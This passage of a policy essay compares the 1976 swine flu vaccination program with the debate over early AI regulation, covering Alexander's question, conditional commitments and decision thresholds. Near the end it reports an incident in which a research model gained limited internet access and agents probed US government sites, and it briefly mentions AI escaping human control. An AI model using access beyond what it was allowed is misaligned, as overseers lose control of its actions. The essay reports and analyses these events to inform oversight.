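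Neustadt and Fineberg give Sencer's objection some credit but side with GAO, which wanted each review to follow the steps of the original decision. By that standard, they think, December might qualify, while June and July do not. They add that a formal meeting would not have helped Ford much in July, because nobody had written down in March what the plan depended on. They recommend setting out which deadline applies to each decision and publishing a detailed list of assumptions before anyone decides. A short version of such a list for 1976, compared with the position four months later, might have looked like this:

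| Assumption in March | Position on 19 July |
|---|---|
| The virus might be spreading unnoticed | No second outbreak anywhere |
| One dose would be enough for everyone | One dose worked poorly for children |
| Eggs would give a high yield of vaccine | Yields were lower than hoped |
| Vaccination could start in the summer | The manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine |
| Contracts could settle liability | The insurers had refused coverage |

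Ford had asked only about the disease. Most of the other assumptions had failed outright, and a review that covered them would have shown him that the program was no longer possible as announced.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred officials to argue using numerical probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected most doctors to refuse, so as the next best method they proposed a question that Alexander had in effect put to Sencer: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and what would we do instead? Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later named this "Alexander's question" in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials can use history, and recommended it as a general test of the presumptions behind a plan.

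Alexander wrote to Sencer in April that there would still be time for caution if no significant outbreak had occurred by September. If one did occur in the United States or the Southern Hemisphere, he would drop the subject.

If Ford had announced this rule in March, with a progress report due in mid-July, Cooper would have had to tell him then that laboratories had confirmed no outbreaks since Fort Dix. Ford could have told the states and manufacturers to prepare to store the vaccine in September unless the virus reappeared. The change would have been much harder to present as a retreat, because he would have been carrying out his March policy.

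The rule would have needed careful wording. Sencer and Millar list mistaken laboratory reports from Washington, Boston, Virginia and Taiwan, so a single positive test could not have been enough to start mass vaccination. Sencer might also have replied that a quiet summer proved little and that vaccination should begin in the autumn anyway. That would have been a legitimate answer to Alexander's question, but Ford would have learned in March that no evidence expected before the autumn could change the plan.

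HEW later adopted something closer to this approach, arranging to proceed in phases for a possible pandemic. GAO, in a report written after HEW had already made that arrangement, urged the department to run its 1978–79 flu program in phases too.

### Pittsburgh and Guillain-Barré syndrome

Once vaccinations began, officials had to explain illnesses and deaths that would have occurred anyway. After the three deaths in Pittsburgh in October, Millar told reporters that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If 100,000 people of that age were vaccinated, roughly that many would die within a day even if the vaccine was harmless.

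CDC's surveillance staff had expected such deaths, and their superiors had occasionally discussed them. But officials did not prepare the public, partly because they feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. When the deaths occurred, a news agency started a national count and the county coroner speculated about a bad batch of vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg consider the episode entirely predictable and think that CDC should have briefed the states and the press beforehand. From mid-October, polls showed that fewer people intended to be vaccinated.

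Guillain-Barré syndrome was a different problem, because the vaccine did appear to add cases. Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's surveillance system, had expected some neurological side effects but did not know how common they would be. In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had become paralyzed after a flu shot. The doctor had just heard about the possible link on an educational cassette tape. Denton Peterson, the state's immunization officer, called CDC, which showed no interest in a single case. Within a week Peterson had three more cases, one of them fatal. When he called again, CDC was just learning of three cases in Alabama, and New Jersey reported one the next day. CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found preliminary signs of a higher risk among vaccinated people.

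Officials suspended the program on 16 December, before they had a firm estimate of the risk. The estimate they had by mid-January was that vaccinated people were about eleven times as likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, with roughly one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate, with a relative risk of 7.6 and about ten excess cases per million vaccinations. Both estimates imply around 400 extra cases among the 40 million people vaccinated, and the January estimate implies about 20 deaths.

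Later flu vaccines have looked much safer. *Neurology and vaccinations* reports that most studies have found either no added risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome or one to three extra cases per million, well below the risk from influenza. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* gives pooled relative risks of 1.15 to 1.22. These results are for other vaccines, so they do not overturn the finding for 1976. Researchers still have not established how a flu vaccine might cause the syndrome.

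### Why a rare side effect was enough

A death rate of one in 2 million is tiny compared with that of a severe pandemic. Let *r* be the risk of death from the vaccine, *d* the risk of death from flu if an epidemic comes, and *e* the share of those deaths that vaccination prevents. Vaccination prevents more deaths than it causes when the chance of an epidemic is greater than *r*/(*ed*).

Sencer's memorandum put the 1918–19 death rate at more than 400 per 100,000 Americans, and Ahart reports that HEW expected the vaccine to protect at least 70 percent of recipients. With those figures, vaccination is worthwhile if the chance of another 1918 is greater than about 1 in 5,600. For an epidemic a hundred times milder, the chance has to be nearly 2 percent. Both thresholds are too low because they leave out people who were paralyzed and survived, and such cases were much more common than deaths.

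By December the true chance could have been above or below these thresholds, and officials had no estimate of their own to defend continuing. People also had to sign a consent form before vaccination, and CDC could not describe a risk on the form until it had measured it. Everyone involved assumed that a pause would in effect end the program. Fineberg told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that the cases would not have been "a blip on the screen" during a pandemic. Because no pandemic came, television could show paralyzed patients but nobody whom the vaccine had visibly saved.

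### What officials could not undo

Officials could reverse some parts of the program easily. They halted the campaign within a day and kept the unused vaccine in storage. Production was a little harder to undo, because the manufacturers had stopped making A/Victoria vaccine to free capacity and had mixed their existing supply with swine flu vaccine. This caused Califano's difficulty in February 1977.

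The program became much less reversible on 1 October 1976, when vaccinations began, because nobody could undo the injections or the injuries. The legal claims also outlasted the program. GAO reported that by 15 December 1978 the government had paid 11 claims, totaling about $36,600. Another 3,329 claims sought $3.2 billion, and nearly 3,000 of those were still pending. The best time for a formal review would therefore have been shortly before vaccinations began.

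Neustadt and Fineberg also count CDC's reputation among the losses. A network science reporter told them that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence." Neustadt and Fineberg expected the damage to last for some years and feared that people would accuse CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed a preventive program. They thought Sencer had focused so much on the worst case that he neglected the likely one, in which there would be side effects and lawsuits but no pandemic.

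*The Swine Flu Affair* puts little blame on the press. It finds little fault with the television coverage it sampled, and it criticizes health officials for expecting journalists simply to pass on their message. Fineberg later recalled that two networks formed opposite views at the start and kept them all year. One had talked to politicians and concluded that scientists were behind the decision, while the other had talked to experts at CDC and concluded that it was political.

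The evidence that the program did lasting damage to public trust is weak. Neustadt and Fineberg write that the effect on the general public seemed small and might even prove positive, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admit that nobody had good information. They are much more confident that doctors, journalists, members of Congress and officials overwhelmingly remembered the program as a fiasco. The low turnout is also a poor measure of distrust, because there was no epidemic and hardly any vaccine for children.

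### The opposite error

Richard Krause became director of NIAID weeks before the Fort Dix outbreak and was still there when AIDS appeared. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he writes that the government may have acted too soon against swine flu and too slowly against AIDS. In *The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks* (2002), Stoto compares the swine flu program with the response to HIV in the blood supply in the early 1980s. He argues that both show a tendency among health officials to take full action or none.

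At a meeting on 4 January 1983, CDC scientists recommended that blood banks screen donors, for example by questioning them about their risks. The National Academies' *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) treats that meeting as one of two critical opportunities for the banks to adopt new screening policies. It also finds that the government responded quickly by its usual standards, so the case was not simply one of neglect. But doctors and officials greatly underestimated how many people without symptoms could transmit the disease, and therefore the danger of waiting.

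Stoto recommends that officials take intermediate measures they can adapt as they learn more, set decision points from the start, and commission studies to resolve the most important uncertainties. Blood banks, for example, could have begun questioning donors in January 1983 and changed the questions as evidence came in. He also wants officials to be open about what they do not know. Two cases chosen to illustrate a tendency cannot show how common it is. The European Environment Agency counts swine flu as a false alarm that led to deaths, but concludes that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments missed. Stoto's advice does not depend on which error is more common.

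## What the case implies for early action on AI

No prominent text on AI policy appears to cite *The Swine Flu Affair*, its 1983 reissue or the 1976 program, and writers on AI policy use other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons with atomic weapons, and *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also draws on early biotechnology and polygraph testing. The nearest comparison is in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, which uses the US government's experience of pandemic preparedness as a case study for handling AI threats to national security. None of the writers discussed below compares AI with the swine flu program, so the parallels with 1976 are this report's own. But they disagree, much as Alexander and Sencer did, about how much to decide before the danger is visible.

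### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and put great effort into being able to regulate it well later. The argument rests on four assumptions: AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or what risks it will bring; its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable; and governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

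They want companies to report information about risks to a government agency and publish their safety plans. They also want audits of those plans, legal protection for whistleblowers, better-funded public testing bodies and faster hiring of experts. They think the burden on companies would be small. By their account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

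A strong argument for building government capacity early is that governments that wait until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion. They may also regulate badly in a panic, which would hurt AI companies as well as the public.

Events soon after the essay appeared fit that prediction. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that let developers give the government up to thirty days' access to a model before release. By its own terms, the order authorized no mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out two days later that the same section laid the groundwork for it. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the government used the voluntary system within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

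Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had been the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, described the result that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The staff of the federal body that tests AI models had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed deregulation now called the improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

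The same events also support an objection, which Winter and Bullock take seriously, that officials with new tools will find reasons to use them. The government had set up a testing arrangement and almost immediately used it to restrict releases. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies. But in June 2026 the White House was behind the restrictions, so only Congress could have provided that check.

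In 1976, the states' plans for mass vaccination became an argument against switching to a stockpile. The states were preparing for a campaign that Ford had already promised, and Winter and Bullock would avoid that kind of commitment. Still, an agency that has spent years preparing to regulate AI may find it hard to conclude that regulation isn't needed.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, and that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worth taking. Mathews reasoned similarly when he treated any chance of an epidemic above zero as enough reason to act. That reasoning is sound for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, but it went wrong in 1976 when officials applied it to vaccinating everyone. It also works better for money than for political capital, because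 officials who use up their credibility on one warning have less for the next, as Neustadt and Fineberg feared would happen to CDC.

### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Ball had made the case for waiting in a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. But he thought governments could take only small steps, because regulation is hard to change once institutions have formed around it and nobody yet knew what governments would be regulating.

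His example was AI that keeps learning after its release. Developers might achieve this by letting a model consult a very large store of text, which would not change how to govern it very much. Or the model might continually alter its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, which would create quite different risks. Ball did not want to write rules that assumed either outcome. The host, Wiblin, summarizes his advice as pursuing "robust" measures that we are unlikely to regret.

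Ball makes exceptions where both the threat and the remedy are well defined. For example, he approves of the government's early work on replacing today's encryption, because quantum computers could break it. Swine flu would have met both conditions, because officials knew what disease they feared and how to make a vaccine against it. That justified producing the vaccine in March 1976, but not deciding then to give it to everyone.

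In the interview, Wiblin argued for passing some rules a little early, because a government that waits for certainty may act too late. Starting sooner also lets it see how its rules work and improve them. He added that the technology will keep changing, so it may never be clear what form it will take.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), Salib had already criticized Ball and others for opposing modest state bills. He argued that many of their objections, such as that terms are vague and regulators overstretched, apply to almost any law, and that rejecting a fairly good bill usually leads to a worse one or none. When he wrote, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

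Ball moved in this direction. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems at length. Ball concluded that capabilities would advance quickly, and in 2025 he supported a more modest successor, SB 53. In *What Should Be Done*, written when he was about to join OpenAI, he wanted Congress to turn the state laws into federal ones and independent experts to audit the leading companies. He had in effect answered Alexander's question after the fact. Answering it in advance would have been more useful, because legislators could have written a bill to take effect when such models appeared.

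In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize a different reason for waiting. They agree that evidence is essential but argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that requires no disclosure may never get the proof it is waiting for. The paper concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and it lists 15 policy goals that would help.

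One reply is that the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels were real, while swine flu shows what can happen when officials require too little evidence before acting. This is a reasonable objection to bans and other burdensome measures, but a very weak one to reporting requirements. In 1976, disease surveillance gave officials much of the evidence that weakened the case for the vaccination program. Their mistake was not deciding beforehand what they would do if the evidence showed no epidemic.

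### Separating the decisions

Preparing to regulate AI differs from regulating it much as making a vaccine differs from giving it to people. Individual AI measures roughly correspond to the decisions that Ford approved together.

| AI measure | Closest counterpart in 1976 | What would be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Surveillance for new outbreaks | Little, apart from leaks of company secrets |
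| Public testing bodies and expert staff | Developing the vaccine and planning its delivery | Little, though staff may grow attached to their plans |
| A legal power to restrict models, unused until a stated sign appears | A vaccine stockpile | The power itself, which later officials could use for other purposes |
| Licensing every new model, or banning the training of more capable ones | Vaccinating everyone | The benefits lost in the meantime, and often the law |

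The last row is the weakest match because a government can lift a ban, while nobody could undo an injection. In AI, the irreversible step is often the one that a precaution would prevent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them or a thief has copied them. Delaying a release can therefore keep choices open in a way that vaccinating people did not.

Laws are harder to reverse than a company's decision to delay. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against a June 2025 proposal that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban feared a patchwork of burdensome state rules, which Winter and Bullock call an almost purely hypothetical problem. By Neustadt and Fineberg's standard, the ban would also have been a premature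 commitment, in this case to doing nothing, because it would have settled ten years of policy before anyone knew which state laws were harmful.

One good argument for committing early is that the political chance to act may not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds from the history of atomic weapons that ambitious proposals become politically possible only briefly. In 1976, Sencer similarly doubted that he could get the White House to approve vaccination later in the year. A legislature can pass the law while it has the votes and have the burdensome parts take effect only if a specified event occurs later.

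### If-then commitments

Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules, which AI policy writers call if-then commitments. Chatham House similarly proposes that countries agree beforehand on "red lines" that would allow international organizations to start crisis measures. Alexander's question suggests that a good rule must specify who looks for the sign, who has to act on it, and what evidence would end the measure.

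According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process on its internal systems if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert the process caused is false. This rule sets a deadline and makes stopping the default, whereas the default in the 1976 swine flu program was to continue. The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that the company's own teams judge the alerts, and the company also bears the losses from stopping.

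Choosing the sign is harder for a law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that regulators, who can act faster than legislators, should define which models a law covers. But a regulator that can change the definition at any time can also change it to avoid acting when that would be awkward. Updating the definition on fixed dates would be safer, so that nobody rewrites it just after a model has met it.

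A rule must also set how strong the evidence has to be before it applies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework defines as critical. A rule that applies only to confirmed cases lets a company keep working while it runs more tests, but one that applies on preliminary evidence will lead to false alarms, like the mistaken reports of swine flu from Boston and Taiwan.

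OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 shows that an organization can take a precaution and then lift it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. When it resumed training, OpenAI kept one restriction, which barred its most advanced training runs from live internet access.

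OpenAI could restart more easily than the officials of 1976 because it alone controlled the work and had described pauses as a normal part of it. However, its condition for resuming was vague. Outsiders could not check whether the condition had been met, because only OpenAI could say whether it was confident. A better condition would have named the safeguards and required someone outside the company to test them.

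### How far the comparison holds

The false alarm over swine flu does not show that warnings about AI are also false. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* makes a similar argument from other cases, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the predictions of mass famine in the 1960s. Mindplex's *The Big One* describes the same reasoning among people who remember the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and treats it as the wrong lesson. A list of only failed warnings, or only correct ones such as those about tobacco and fossil fuels, cannot show how often warnings come true.

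We can learn very little from a single case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that warnings of a certain kind come true 10 percent of the time or 1 percent. After one false alarm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to about 48 percent. Even if the higher rate is correct, nine in ten warnings will be false, but acting on them may still be worthwhile.

Swine flu was also an easier problem than AI in several ways. Specialists had past pandemics to study. Laboratories could test for the virus, and officials could count cases to see whether it was spreading. Trials could show whether the vaccine worked. AI has no comparable record of past disasters. Wiblin told Ball that people gave very different odds for AI catastrophes and still agreed surprisingly little after long discussion, especially about systems escaping human control. Ball writes that nobody quite knows what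 an excellent safety standard would contain.

The condition from the vaccine example shows how these differences matter. Let *C* now be the cost of a restriction, *L* the loss that imposing it at once would prevent, and *f* the share of that loss that a government could still prevent if it waited for a clearer sign. Acting at once is better when the chance of the danger is greater than

*C* / [*C* + (1 − *f*)*L*].

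With *C* again set at an invented 100 units, the chance that justifies acting at once is:

| Loss prevented by acting at once (*L*) | *f* = 80% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If the harm is very large and irreversible, and no clear sign will come in time, even a 0.5 percent chance of it is enough to justify an early restriction. But *L* includes only the loss that the restriction would prevent. If a restriction aimed at the larger loss has a one in ten chance of working, *L* falls from 20,000 to 2,000 and the threshold rises to 4.8 percent. People who favor early restrictions therefore have to show both that the danger is serious and that the restrictions would work.

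Much of the disagreement between Ball and his critics is about *f*. Ball expects AI to spread slowly through the physical world, because organizations take years to replace their equipment, and he expects a shortage of computing power to hold back research for at least five years. That would leave time to react. Wiblin pointed out that some people expect AI to automate its own development and then make ten or twenty years of progress in a week or a month. This possibility plays the same role as "jet spread" did in 1976. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that, since ideas leaked even from the atomic bomb project, a leading developer of AI would have rivals close behind and little time for safety work it had put off until the end.

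Governments can also raise *f*, for example by slowing the fastest route to danger. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. A legal limit would be a commitment with its own drawbacks, but it would give governments more time to respond to whatever happened next.

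Preparation raises *f* at a lower cost. In the first row of the table, a government that can still prevent 30 percent of the loss after waiting should act at once if the chance of the danger is above 6.7 percent. If better monitoring and trained staff raise that share to 80 percent, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Ball's case for waiting is therefore much stronger if governments make the preparations that Winter and Bullock recommend. Rockefeller's suggestion that the military plan a much faster vaccination campaign could have had the same effect in 1976.
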